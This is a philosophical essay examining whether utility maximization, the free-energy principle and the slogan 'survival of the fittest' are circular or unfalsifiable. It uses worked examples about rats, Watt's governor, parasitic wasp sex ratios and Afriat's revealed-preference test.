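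Suppose a mechanic connects the linkage backwards, so that the valve opens as the engine speeds up. The engine races to its top speed, say 300. Under the old model, the governor's observations become more and more surprising. Under a model that expects 300, they are unsurprising. The description excludes the backwards governor only if we fix the expected speed in advance, and a mechanic would choose that speed based on what the engine is for. As the title suggests, the predictions belong to whoever is describing the governor.

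Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, make a broader claim about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect a numerical reward. They say that any reinforcement-learning algorithm that meets their assumptions can in theory be rewritten as an active inference algorithm that behaves identically under some implicit models of predictions and preferences.

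Their main assumption is that the agent is "precise", meaning that it responds deterministically to its environment when the environment is described in enough detail. They say this always holds for agents that obey classical mechanics. They then define the agent's predictions as the probabilities of what happens to it given a course of action, and its preferences as the probabilities of the same events when the action isn't specified. These definitions imply that the expected free energy of a course of action equals minus the logarithm of its probability, so the agent's most likely course of action always has the lowest expected free energy.

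We can check this on the rat that always goes away from the lit lamp. Suppose the left lamp lights up on 70 percent of trials. Before either lamp is lit, the probability that the rat will go right is 0.7, and −log 0.7 = 0.357. If the rat goes right, the left lamp must have been lit. Every situation compatible with this is 1/0.7 times as probable as it was before we knew the action, so the expected free energy is log(1/0.7), which is also 0.357. For going left, both quantities are 1.204. They are also equal for a rat that always goes toward the lit lamp, with the values for left and right swapped.

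This result is stronger than the complete class theorem because it covers a rule that no prior about the food can justify. It does this by treating whatever usually happens to the rat as what the rat prefers. That is fine as a way of describing agents. Da Costa and colleagues recommend it partly for comparing the assumptions behind different algorithms, and rewriting two algorithms in the same form may well make their differences easier to see. But being able to rewrite an algorithm this way isn't evidence that it has any particular goal.

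*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) similarly concludes that a system that settles into a steady state "will appear to behave in a Bayes optimal fashion", where the loss is the surprise of observations under the generative model the agent entails. It also notes that the treatments it draws on assume the steady state and then describe the resulting behavior. This assumption excludes systems that never settle down, and the free-energy principle places other conditions on physical systems. Among the remaining systems, the state a system settles into determines what it is described as seeking.

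### Two possible limits

Expected free energy includes an information term that ordinary utility functions lack, and theorists don't choose this term to suit the behavior. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) emphasizes this difference, contrasting the arbitrary reward functions of a rival approach with an expected free energy that "can be motivated from first principles". But theorists still choose the preference distribution, and they can usually choose one that cancels the information term.

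Suppose the rat can look at the lamps or keep its eyes shut, and it has preferences over three observations: left lamp, right lamp and darkness. If it gives each a preference of one third, looking scores 1.099 − 0.193 = 0.906 and keeping its eyes shut scores 1.099, so it looks. If it gives the lamps 0.3 each and darkness 0.4, looking scores 1.011 and keeping its eyes shut scores 0.916, so its mild preference for darkness outweighs the information it would gain by looking. Learning which of two sides the food is on is worth at most log 2 = 0.693, so a rat that prefers darkness more than twice as much as each lamp will keep its eyes shut however reliable the lamps are.

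The information term does exclude some behavior. Suppose the rat could also watch a second pair of lamps that light up at random. Each pair lights up on the left half the time, so if the rat observes only "left" or "right", the two pairs score the same under every preference distribution. The information term then favors the informative pair, so a rat that knows how both pairs work but keeps watching the random one doesn't minimize expected free energy under any preferences. A theorist can still make this behavior optimal by counting "left, on the random pair" as a separate observation that the rat prefers.

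The information term also gives meaning to the strength of preferences. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change what an agent chooses, but multiplying the logarithms of the rat's preferences by ten makes it give up much less of what it likes in order to learn something. An experimenter could measure the strength of the rat's preferences by testing how much food it will give up to look at the lamps, provided that the preferences stay the same between tests.

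Another limit comes from the generative model. Active inference researchers sometimes use preferences over hidden states and preferences over observations in the same derivation, and the two have to agree. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, give an example with two states and two observations, where each state produces its matching observation 60 percent of the time. Suppose the agent wants the first observation with probability 0.8. If c is the preference for the first state, we need

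0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.8,

which gives c = 2. The preference for the other state would have to be −1, and neither number is a probability. With this model the preference for the first observation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The rat's preference of 0.9 for the left arm would require observations that are at least 90 percent reliable.

This restriction is real but easy to avoid. In a later version of the paper, Champion and colleagues say that preferences over states are always valid, and that standard implementations can plan sensibly with preferences over either states or observations. The problem arises only when the same framework needs both. A theorist who is free to choose the generative model can also raise the reliability from 60 to 90 percent, which gives an allowed value of c = 0.875.

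Champion and colleagues found that expected free energy can also be defined in more than one way. One definition measures how far predicted observations are from preferred ones. It yields all four commonly used formulas, but they found no rigorous justification for it in the literature. Another compares hidden states instead, and it has a justification but yields only two of the formulas. So the claim that a behavior minimizes expected free energy may mean different things under different definitions.

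### The dark room

If organisms minimize surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected will happen. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version of this objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He says the dark room has little appeal and is a biological dead end, and concludes that perception and action can't be only about reducing surprise.

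The usual reply is that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem "merely a misapprehension" about what surprise means. On this view, agents have prior beliefs, some of them inherited, about the situations they will be in, and most would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that people don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might. If a person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.1 and a bat's gives it 0.9, darkness has a surprise of 2.303 for the person and 0.105 for the bat, so the person leaves and the bat stays.

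This reply answers the objection that the theory makes a false prediction, but it does this by letting the prediction depend on the model. If we learn about the model only by watching the animal, we can explain any behavior. If a person stayed in the dark for a month, we would have to say that their model gives darkness a high probability. The reply is stronger when we have evidence for the expectations other than the behavior itself. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* mentions an inherited aversion to dehydration, and a physiologist can measure how much water an animal needs without watching where it goes. The theory then predicts that the animal will leave a room with no water.

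Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, also relied on priors to answer puzzles from Chris Thornton. Thornton had asked how the mechanism would work when sensory samples are ambiguous, and Friston replied that priors resolve the ambiguity. He said this was "not theoretical hand waving", because researchers in biophysics routinely use the same method on problems that the data alone can't settle. This is a good defense of priors stated before looking at the data, but it is less helpful for priors inferred from the behavior they are supposed to explain.

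The word "expect" is also a problem. A rat that has spent a week in a dark room will predict more darkness, if it learns at all. Levine points out that if an agent's goal were simply its own prediction, it would minimize surprise by going to the most predictable place it could find. The reply therefore needs a preference distribution that stays the same while the agent's predictions change. Champion and colleagues say that some earlier papers treated the two as one distribution, and insist on separating them. Once they are separated, "people expect not to sit in dark rooms" means that people prefer not to, which is probably true but is also what a utility theorist would have said.

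The information term offers a separate answer. A dark room teaches the agent nothing, so the agent will leave to look around even if it has no preference between observations. But a strong enough liking for darkness reverses the prediction, as with the rat that kept its eyes shut.

### What proponents concede

Friston and his co-authors have called the free-energy principle "(almost) tautological", and other papers by proponents make related concessions. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* presents the principle as a method for describing the behavior of certain kinds of things, and says that what it calls sentient behavior "can be so elemental as to be trivial", giving a thermostat as an example. *Sophisticated Inference* says that active inference "does not pretend to replace existing formulations" and just provides a framework from which most, and arguably all, normative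 optimization schemes follow as special cases. These modest descriptions are hard to reconcile with treating a successful redescription of behavior in free-energy terms as evidence about how a brain works.

In 2012 Friston and colleagues themselves argued that it is tautological to explain behavior as maximizing value. Optimal behavior maximizes value, they wrote, but value is just the function that optimal behavior maximizes. They argued that active inference resolves this problem by replacing values with prior beliefs. But this doesn't obviously help, because the explanation is still circular if an animal's behavior is the only evidence for its beliefs.

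They answer that we can study where prior beliefs come from, whereas a theory that starts from a value function doesn't explain where that function comes from. An animal's expectations at a given moment depend on what it has learned, and what it can learn depends on how its brain developed. In their account, learning and development also maximize the evidence for a model of the world. This would give the theory content if we could find out what these slower processes produce without looking at the behavior we want to explain, for instance by controlling what a rat learns before we put it in the maze. For the expectations an animal is born with, they appeal to evolution, suggesting that natural selection may select between models. That part of the explanation is at least as circular as the theory of natural selection it relies on.

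## Is "survival of the fittest" circular in the same way?

An appeal to evolution helps Friston only if natural selection explains something, and critics have long doubted that it does. The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Fitness*, biologists have often strengthened the critics' case by defining fitness as an organism's rate of reproduction. The biologist C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

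Suppose dark moths are becoming more common in a wood where soot has blackened the trees, and a biologist explains this by saying that dark moths are fitter there. If "fitter" means only that they leave more offspring, the biologist has said only that dark moths leave more offspring because they leave more offspring. Pence and Ramsey argue in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* that if we define fitness by what actually happens to organisms, fitness can't cause those outcomes.

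We might instead define fitness as how well an organism's traits suit its surroundings. On Dennett's version, one organism is fitter than another if its traits do more to solve the "design problems" it faces in its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can say how many such problems there are, or how to measure success in solving them. If we try to be precise, every design problem turns out to be part of the problem of leaving descendants, so we are again defining fitness by reproductive success.

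### Popper's retraction

Popper helped to spread the charge in 1974, when he argued that evolutionary theory contains no testable laws and called it "almost tautological", nearly the phrase that Friston would later use for his own principle. In a 1978 passage that appears in *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010), he blamed this view on the influence of eminent Darwinists. He found similar remarks in Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and George Gaylord Simpson. Waddington had called natural selection a tautology but also credited it with enormous explanatory power. Since a tautology explains nothing, Popper thought something must be wrong.

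Popper's original solution was to treat natural selection as a "metaphysical research programme". He thought nobody could test it, but that it raised detailed problems in many fields and showed biologists what an acceptable answer would look like. Griffiths and his co-authors say something similar about Bayesian frameworks in psychology. In 1978 Popper still thought that natural selection guided research in this way, but he recanted his claim that it was untestable. He said that biologists had tested Mendelian genetics and common ancestry well. Natural selection was harder to test severely than comparable theories in physics or chemistry, but there were some tests, and biologists could watch selection happening in the spread of dark moths.

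*Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (2017) argues that Popper never changed his mind about the substance of his original claim, whatever he himself thought. His two positions may be more compatible than the word "recantation" suggests, because the bare principle of natural selection could rule out nothing while a specific claim about moths rules out a good deal. For example, if birds caught dark and pale moths equally often on black bark, the usual explanation of why dark moths spread would be hard to defend.

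### Lightning and luck

The best-known reply to the charge of circularity redefines fitness as a propensity. Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that an organism's fitness is its tendency to leave offspring, regardless of how many it actually leaves.

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Identical twins are standing together in a forest when lightning kills one of them. The other goes on to have children. If fitness is actual reproductive success, the survivor was fitter, and his greater fitness is supposed to explain why he had more children. But the twins had the same genes and abilities, and the difference between them was luck. On the propensity interpretation, the twins were equally fit, just as two identical glasses are equally fragile even if somebody drops only one of them, so fitness doesn't explain why one twin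 had more children.

Brandon measured the propensity by the average number of offspring, weighting each possible number by its probability. Suppose each twin had a 20 percent chance of no children, a 50 percent chance of two and a 30 percent chance of four. Each then had a fitness of 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, although one had no children and the other may have had four. Since an organism's fitness can differ from its actual number of offspring, the claim that one organism outbred another because it was fitter can be false.

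*Fitness and the Twins* (Sober 2020) argues that evolutionary theory has no commitment either way about whether the twins were equally fit, because it is fundamentally about the fitness of traits and not of particular individuals. A trait's fitness is easier to estimate than a dead twin's chances because many organisms can share the trait. For example, a biologist can use thousands of dark moths to estimate how well they do in one wood, then check the estimate in another.

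### Which measure of fitness?

The average number of offspring is a poor measure of fitness. In an example of Brandon's, one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two. If every descendant breeds in the same pattern, then after ten generations the steady line has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and the variable line has 3⁵ = 243. Pence and Ramsey add that some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves the number of offspring unchanged but makes all of them sterile, and that an organism that reproduces earlier is usually fitter than one that has the same number of offspring later.

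Brandon's remedy was to subtract a correction that depends on the variance in offspring numbers. He acknowledged that nobody can specify its form without knowing the details of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this threatens to bring the triviality back, because an endless list of corrections isn't a definition, and choosing the right one often means assuming what natural selection was supposed to explain. A biologist who chooses the correction after counting the descendants has much the same freedom as the economist who gives good B a special value on the first day.

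Pence and Ramsey avoid this by proposing one formula for all cases. Roughly, it measures how fast an organism's possible lines of descent, taken together, grow per generation in the very long run. The steady organism gets 2 and the variable one gets √3, or about 1.73. The fly with sterile offspring gets 0, because every line of descent ends. The formula has difficulties, since it gives 0 to any organism whose possible lines of descent all die out eventually, and it may not have a definite value if they fluctuate wildly. But it does limit what a biologist can say after seeing the results.

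### Does Darwin need the slogan?

In 1986 the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters objected that Mills and Beatty had tried to show that Darwinian explanations aren't circular, when the critics were mainly attacking the principle that the fittest survive as either tautological or untestable. He argued that the propensity interpretation can't answer that criticism.

If fitness is a tendency to leave offspring, the principle becomes the claim that organisms with a greater tendency to leave offspring will probably leave more of them. Anyone who understands what a tendency is already accepts this. And if the fitter organism leaves fewer offspring, the principle's defenders can blame bad luck, as they should in the case of the twins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more optimistic, because a tendency to reproduce doesn't guarantee reproduction. This shows that the principle isn't a tautology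 like "all tables are tables", but it doesn't make the principle informative.

Waters didn't think that this was a problem for Darwin. He argued that the slogan, which the critics took to be Darwin's whole theory, is not part of it. The theory includes the idea that some organisms are fitter than others, and we infer that the fitter ones will reproduce more. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a patient has a weak heart infers that the patient is at risk, without needing a law that people with a greater tendency to have heart attacks have more of them. Brandon disagrees, and regards something like the slogan as a law of nature that all general explanations by natural selection presuppose.

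Waters's view seems right insofar as the informative claims lie outside the phrase "survival of the fittest." The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection: organisms vary, the variants differ in fitness, and the variation is heritable. Any of these can fail. If a moth's color depended only on how much soot it ate as a caterpillar, birds could eat pale moths for a century without making later generations darker.

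### Predicting the share of sons

Some evolutionary models predict numbers. When animals find mates throughout the population, the standard models predict that mothers will produce as many sons as daughters. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton considered animals that mate where they hatch, before the females leave. Many parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs on or in other insects, do this. Brothers then compete with each other for mates, which biologists call local mate competition.

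*Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues, 2023) derives Hamilton's result by asking when a mother could do better by changing her own share of sons. Suppose two mothers each lay 100 eggs on the same patch, and every mother in the population lays 25 sons and 75 daughters. A mother passes on her genes through her daughters and the females her sons mate with, so her score is the total number of both. With 75 daughters and half of the patch's 150 matings going to her sons, each mother scores 75 + 75 = 150. If one mother lays 50 sons instead while the other keeps to 25, her sons get two thirds of 125 matings and she scores 50 + 83 = 133. If she lays only 10, she scores 90 + 47 = 137. Any number of sons other than 25 gives her a lower score.

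For n mothers on a patch, the share of sons from which no mother can gain by departing is

(n − 1)/2n.

For one mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

The formula assumes that both sexes have the same number of sets of chromosomes. In wasps, daughters come from fertilized eggs and sons from unfertilized ones. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that inbreeding in such species makes daughters more closely related to their mothers but doesn't change how closely sons are related to them, which lowers the best share of sons further. When all mothers are on equal terms, Lehtonen and colleagues' equations for wasps reduce to (n − 1)(2n − 1)/n(4n − 1).

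| Mothers on the patch | Predicted share of sons, Hamilton's formula | Predicted share of sons, wasp genetics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | as few as needed | as few as needed |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

A biologist can fill in this table without looking at any sex ratio, by counting the mothers on a patch, checking that the offspring mate before leaving it, and looking up how the species determines sex. The model would be wrong if half the offspring were sons however many mothers shared a patch, or if the share of sons fell as the number of mothers grew.

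### What the wasps did

In *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation*, Cook, Boulton and colleagues (2018) studied *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They let 135 females lay eggs alone, 135 in groups of five and 135 in groups of ten. In each group they followed one female, whose companions came from a red-eyed strain so that eye color would identify her offspring. The share of sons rose with group size, as Hamilton's theory predicts. This is evidence against a fixed share of one half, but it would also fit any theory that predicted an increase, whatever its size.

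The wasps don't seem to count mothers, though. In *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to identify which wild *Nasonia* female had laid which eggs. A female's share of sons depended on how many eggs she had laid on a host compared with the other females there. It didn't depend directly on the number of females on the patch, or on whether they were relatives. The sons of a female who lays only a few of the eggs on a host will compete mostly with other females' sons, so Hamilton's reasoning still applies. But more elaborate versions of his theory had identified relatedness as a factor.

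*The Comparative Biology of Genetic Variation for Conditional Sex Ratio Behavior* (Orzack, Parker and Gladstone, 1991) compared 12 strains of the same wasp from one natural population, in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 mothers. The strains produced different sex ratios at every group size. Under simple assumptions about the population, this means the strains differ in fitness, so they can't all be producing the best sex ratio.

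The prediction does much worse for wasps of the genus *Sclerodermus*, in which several mothers paralyze a host together and then look after the young for weeks. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* reports an average share of sons of 0.032 across 110 broods of one species. Broods with several mothers had far fewer sons than the theory predicts, and even for two mothers the predicted share is 0.21. The share of sons did rise with the number of mothers, as predicted, but this was because mothers in larger groups produced fewer daughters. Each mother produced about 0.8 sons on average regardless of group size. A check of only the trend's direction would have missed this and counted the result as support for the theory.

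Biologists have suggested several repairs. One is to allow for the mothers being related. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, worked out how mothers should respond to sharing a patch with their sisters, but in *Sclerodermus* relatedness changes the prediction too little to explain the broods. Another suggestion is that females who help each other benefit from having more daughters. Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, show that cooperation between related females can reduce the share of sons below Hamilton's prediction. Lehtonen and colleagues, however, think the effect predicted by a formal model of cooperation is too small to explain *Sclerodermus*.

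They propose instead that a few dominant mothers kill the other mothers' sons. If d of the n mothers are dominant and their sons survive, the share of sons in the brood becomes (d − 1)/(n + d). With ten mothers, two of them dominant, this is 1/12, or about 0.08, whereas Hamilton's formula gives 0.45. The share in adult broods of *Sclerodermus* is typically around 0.1.

Lehtonen and colleagues already knew the sex ratios when they proposed this, so the agreement alone isn't much evidence. They have some other support, since larger mothers and mothers who lay earlier sometimes produce most of the sons. Mothers also sometimes eat eggs and larvae, but Lehtonen and colleagues say there is no direct evidence that they kill sons in particular. Someone could refute the proposal by watching the broods and finding that no mother kills any sons. The theorist who supposes that the rat goes against the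 lamp because it thinks the lamps are reversed ought to look for similar evidence.

### Just-so stories

Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who defends the free-energy principle, appeals to evolution to answer the charge that the principle is trivial. He grants that a theorist can take any belief a person holds and attribute to their brain whatever priors would have led to it. If the theory offered only this, it would explain nothing. But biologists can tell just-so stories too. As a hoax, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran once made up an evolutionary explanation of why gentlemen prefer blondes, and some people reportedly took it seriously. No serious person thinks this refutes the theory of evolution, because the evidence for it is so strong. Hohwy concludes that the free-energy principle can likewise invite just-so stories at a general level and still provide good explanations in detail.

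This is a good reply to anyone who thinks just-so stories show the principle to be false, but a weaker one to someone who says the principle has no content. We can dismiss Ramachandran's story as a joke without dismissing evolutionary theory because we have evidence for evolution, and Hohwy admits that there is nowhere near as much evidence for the free-energy principle. He adds that theorists should have independent evidence for the priors they use, such as experiments showing people expect light to come from above. So the analogy shows only that the free-energy principle could be in the same position as evolutionary theory.

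Much of the evidence for evolution is also evidence for common ancestry, which could be true even if natural selection had caused little of the change. So it is fairer to compare particular free-energy models with particular models of selection, such as Hamilton's. Biology looks less impressive in that comparison, as *Sclerodermus* shows, but it still has an advantage. A biologist can observe the inputs to Hamilton's model, which are the number of mothers and the place where their offspring mate, without knowing the sex ratio.

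Biologists also recognize changes that selection doesn't explain. If lightning kills most of the dark moths in a small wood, pale moths become more common through drift, or change due to chance. Hohwy mentions that the discovery of drift forced biologists to give up the idea that selection is the only mechanism of evolution, and he asks whether something similar could happen to the free-energy principle. He doubts that anyone could restrict the principle to part of what the brain does, because he thinks it would be too great a coincidence if two separate explanations accounted for something as fundamental as an organism's ability to keep itself going. But this leaves the principle without a counterpart to drift, and evolutionary theory would be much emptier if biologists could never attribute a change to drift.

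Hohwy suggests observations that would falsify the principle. On his account, the signals passing from higher to lower levels of the brain must predict both what the lower-level signals will be and how reliable they are, so the principle would be false if neuroscientists found otherwise. More generally, he suggests that a creature that stayed within a limited set of states without doing anything to stay there would also falsify it. He notes that a rock meets this description. But we wouldn't call a rock a creature, and one could limit the principle to things that move through all the states they are expected to occupy.

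### A definition and a fitted model

The three charges differ in what the critic says the theorist is free to choose.

| | Maximizing utility | Minimizing free energy | Survival of the fittest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is left free | What counts as an outcome, and its value | The hidden states, the prior, how observations depend on the states, and the preferences | What "fitness" means, and how to measure it |
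| What the mathematics proves | Every policy maximizes some utility function over histories | Every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, or a limit of such rules; many learning algorithms have an equivalent free-energy description | If fitness is the number of offspring, the fittest leave the most offspring |
| What is ruled out | No policy, until someone fixes the outcomes | Rules that another rule beats, but only for fixed states and payoffs; systems that never settle down | Nothing, if fitness is the number of offspring |
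| What restores content | Naming outcomes and values before seeing the choices | Evidence about the model from outside the behavior | A claim about which traits help and why, such as Hamilton's |

"Survival of the fittest" is said to be circular because, if "fitness" means actual survival and reproduction, the same quantity appears on both sides of the explanation. Defining fitness as a tendency to survive and reproduce removes the circularity without requiring any new facts about moths. Redefining "utility" or "free energy" wouldn't help in the same way, because the twitching of the robot on the floor and the value that explains it are already different things. The objection there is that the theorist fitted the model afterwards, choosing the value after watching the robot twitch.

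The complaint about models becomes a complaint about definitions when theorists define utility or preferences by what those terms are supposed to explain. If an economist defines a person's utility as whatever their choices maximize, then "people maximize utility" is true by definition, just as "the fittest reproduce most" is for Waddington. Da Costa and his co-authors do something similar when they define an agent's preferences by what usually happens to it. So a critic of either theory needs to know which definition its defender uses.

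Biologists face both complaints. Mills and Beatty's definition settles the one about the meaning of "fitness", but it doesn't stop someone from inventing a story about blondes, or about how a wasp benefits from having few sons. Preventing that takes a model whose inputs someone can check. The comparison with evolution is less comforting to defenders of utility theory and the free-energy principle than it first appears, because those theories' main problem isn't the one that biologists solved by changing a definition.

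### Williams's objection

Hohwy discusses two very different claims. One is about what the brain's descending signals carry, and the other is about anything that stays within a limited set of states, such as a rock. The philosopher Daniel Williams argued in 2021 that defenders of the free-energy principle equivocate between claims of these two kinds.

On what Williams calls the descriptive reading, the principle is that we can redescribe any self-organizing system that continues to exist as minimizing free energy. On the explanatory reading, such systems continue to exist because they do something in particular, which in brains has consequences for how neurons work. Williams accepts that the descriptive claim may well hold for every such system, but it has no important implications for how the brain works. The explanatory claim would have such implications, but nothing shows that a system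 must satisfy it in order to exist. The argument he criticizes combines the certainty of the descriptive claim with the implications of the explanatory one.

We can describe an animal that keeps its body at 37°C as avoiding observations that are surprising under a model that expects 37°C. This description is correct whether the animal's brain compares the predictions of a detailed world model with incoming signals or the animal has only a reflex that makes it shiver when it is cold. So we can't work out from the description which of the two the animal has, just as we can't learn from the free-energy account of Watt's governor how its arms are connected to its valve.

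The meaning of "utility" can shift in the same way. Under the kind of definition Sen criticized, even a nurse who gives away her savings is maximizing her own utility. Anyone who then concludes that people are selfish has changed the meaning of "utility" from whatever a person's choices maximize to that person's own benefit. Similarly, the robot on the floor maximizes some utility function, since everything does, but the function that makes its twitching optimal gives us no reason to expect it to want to protect itself from being kicked.

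Claims about adaptation allow the same mistake. We know without studying a common trait that it was fit enough not to disappear, but this doesn't show that it became common because it helped its bearers. It may have spread through drift or as a by-product of something else that was useful. A biologist makes a similar mistake by reasoning that *Sclerodermus* mothers must benefit from having few sons because they have few sons and selection shapes sex ratios. In Lehtonen and colleagues' model, the mothers whose sons die don't benefit from losing them.

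Defenders of the free-energy principle can answer that they don't rely on the inference Williams describes. Friston and his co-authors claim falsifiability only for specific models, and they distinguish the principle from process theories, which describe how neurons carry out the minimization. On this view the principle is a source of hypotheses, which experiments then test. Popper thought natural selection could guide research in this way even when he believed it was untestable.

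This answer works for anyone who keeps to it. A researcher may take an idea about neurons from the free-energy principle, an engineering textbook or anywhere else, and the source doesn't matter if experiments support the idea. But the researcher can't then claim extra support for it because everything that exists minimizes free energy. Hohwy also can't use the principle's universal scope to argue that it should displace rival explanations. A description that fits every system of a given kind is not an alternative to an account of how one of them works, so an engineer can explain the governor by its arms and valve without showing that the free-energy description is wrong.

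## When can a choice pattern refute utility maximization?

Economists can't observe a shopper's utility, so to test whether she maximizes it, they limit in advance what it can depend on. They assume that it depends only on how much she buys of each good on a list. They also assume that her tastes don't change during the study and that she always prefers more to less. Under these assumptions, some sets of purchases don't fit any utility function.

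### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their purchases. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have had another for the same money or less, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she must like the one she bought strictly better, since she could have bought the other and spent the change on more of something.

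Suppose that on Monday apples cost €2 a kilo and pears cost €1. A shopper with €10 buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends €10 on 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears.

| | Cost at Monday's prices | Cost at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's basket (4 apples, 2 pears) | €10 | €8 |
| Tuesday's basket (2 apples, 4 pears) | €8 | €10 |

On each day she could have bought the other day's basket and kept €2, so she prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's and Tuesday's to Monday's. No utility function can rank each basket above the other. This refutation depends on the assumption that she prefers more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases, just as it fits any robot's behavior.

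A set of purchases can contradict utility maximization even when no two of them conflict. A shopper might reveal that she prefers basket A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits a continuous, strictly increasing utility function exactly when it contains no cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict preference. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP.

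It is easy to see that a cycle rules out a utility function. The surprising part is that nothing else does, and the proof of this constructs the function. For each purchase t, we look for a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t, which represents how much an extra euro was worth to the shopper at the time. These numbers must satisfy

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t)

for every pair of purchases s and t. Here p_t · x_s is what basket s would have cost at the prices of purchase t, and p_t · x_t is what the shopper actually spent. For the shopper above, the two conditions are

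u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − 2λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − 2λ_Tue.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ_Mon − 2λ_Tue, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Suppose another shopper buys 2 kilos of apples and 6 of pears on Monday, and 6 of apples and 2 of pears on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost €14 on the other day, so she has revealed no preference between them. We can set both utility levels to 0 and both λs to 1. Under Afriat's method, the utility of a basket with *a* kilos of apples and *b* kilos of pears is then the smaller of 2*a* + *b* − 10 and *a* + 2*b* − 10. Both her baskets score 0, and nothing she could have afforded on either day scores higher.

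This function needn't describe what she wants, because many other functions fit the same two purchases. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that such data usually only set bounds on a person's preferences. A shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on pears may just be following a rule of thumb, but she will also pass, because her choices maximize the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears.

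Afriat later proposed a measure of how far a set of purchases is from passing. We treat a purchase as revealing a preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost less than some fraction e of what the shopper spent. The efficiency index is the highest e at which the cycles disappear. Our first shopper spent €10 each day when the other basket cost €8, so her index is 0.8 and she wasted up to a fifth of her money. A trader with somewhere to store fruit could buy each basket for €8 on one day and sell it to her for €10 on the other. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies Afriat's test to language models, notes that the index can equal 1 even for purchases that contain a cycle if one basket costs exactly as much as another.

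### Changing the list of goods

The contradiction in the shopper's purchases disappears if we count Monday's and Tuesday's apples as different goods, which is the fine individuation that Dreier and Broome disagreed about. If we date every good this way, everything she buys in her life becomes one basket bought from one lifetime budget. A single choice can't form a cycle, so nothing she buys can count against the hypothesis that she maximizes utility.

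Leaving a good out of the data has a similar effect. Crawford and De Rock report that Hal Varian showed in 1988 that if economists have no record of one good's prices, or none of its quantities, they can always fill in the missing numbers so that the purchases pass. Suppose our shopper also smokes, cigarettes cost €1 each on both days, and nobody recorded how many she bought. If she bought none on Monday and three on Tuesday, Tuesday's purchases would have cost €11 on Monday. That is more than she spent on Monday, so choosing Monday's purchases no longer shows that she preferred them to Tuesday's.

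Every survey leaves something out, so economists often assume separability, which here means that the shopper's preferences between apples and pears don't depend on how much she smokes. This assumption may be false, but without one like it, no survey could refute utility maximization.

### Would a random shopper fail?

Suppose a shopper picks a basket at random each day from all those that cost exactly €10. On Monday she buys between 0 and 5 kilos of apples, with every amount equally likely, and spends the rest on pears. Her basket would cost less than €10 on Tuesday only if it has more than 3⅓ kilos of apples, which happens a third of the time. Likewise, Tuesday's basket would have been cheaper on Monday a third of the time. She fails the test only if both things happen, so she fails one time in nine.

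So passing the test on these two days is weak evidence that someone maximizes utility. If she had €25 to spend on Tuesday instead of €10, passing would be no evidence at all. She could then afford all of Monday's possible baskets on Tuesday and none of Tuesday's on Monday, so no pair of choices could form a cycle. In general, choices can fail the test only if budget lines cross.

In 1987 Stephen Bronars suggested measuring the power of a test by the probability that random choices will fail it, which is 1/9 in our example. Random choice is a convenient alternative to utility maximization, but Crawford and De Rock point out that there are many others and no obvious benchmark. A shopper who spends 80 percent of her money on whichever fruit costs more that day would always fail the test, while the shopper who splits her money evenly would always pass.

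The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a score, called predictive success, for theories that predict only which outcomes are possible. It is the proportion of people whose behavior fits the theory minus the theory's area, which is the share of all possible behavior that the theory allows. In our example, the area is 8/9. If 89 of 100 shoppers passed our test, predictive success would be about zero, because about that many would pass by choosing at random. Even if all 100 passed, it would be only 0.11. A theory that allows all behavior fits everyone, but its area is 1, so its predictive success is always zero.

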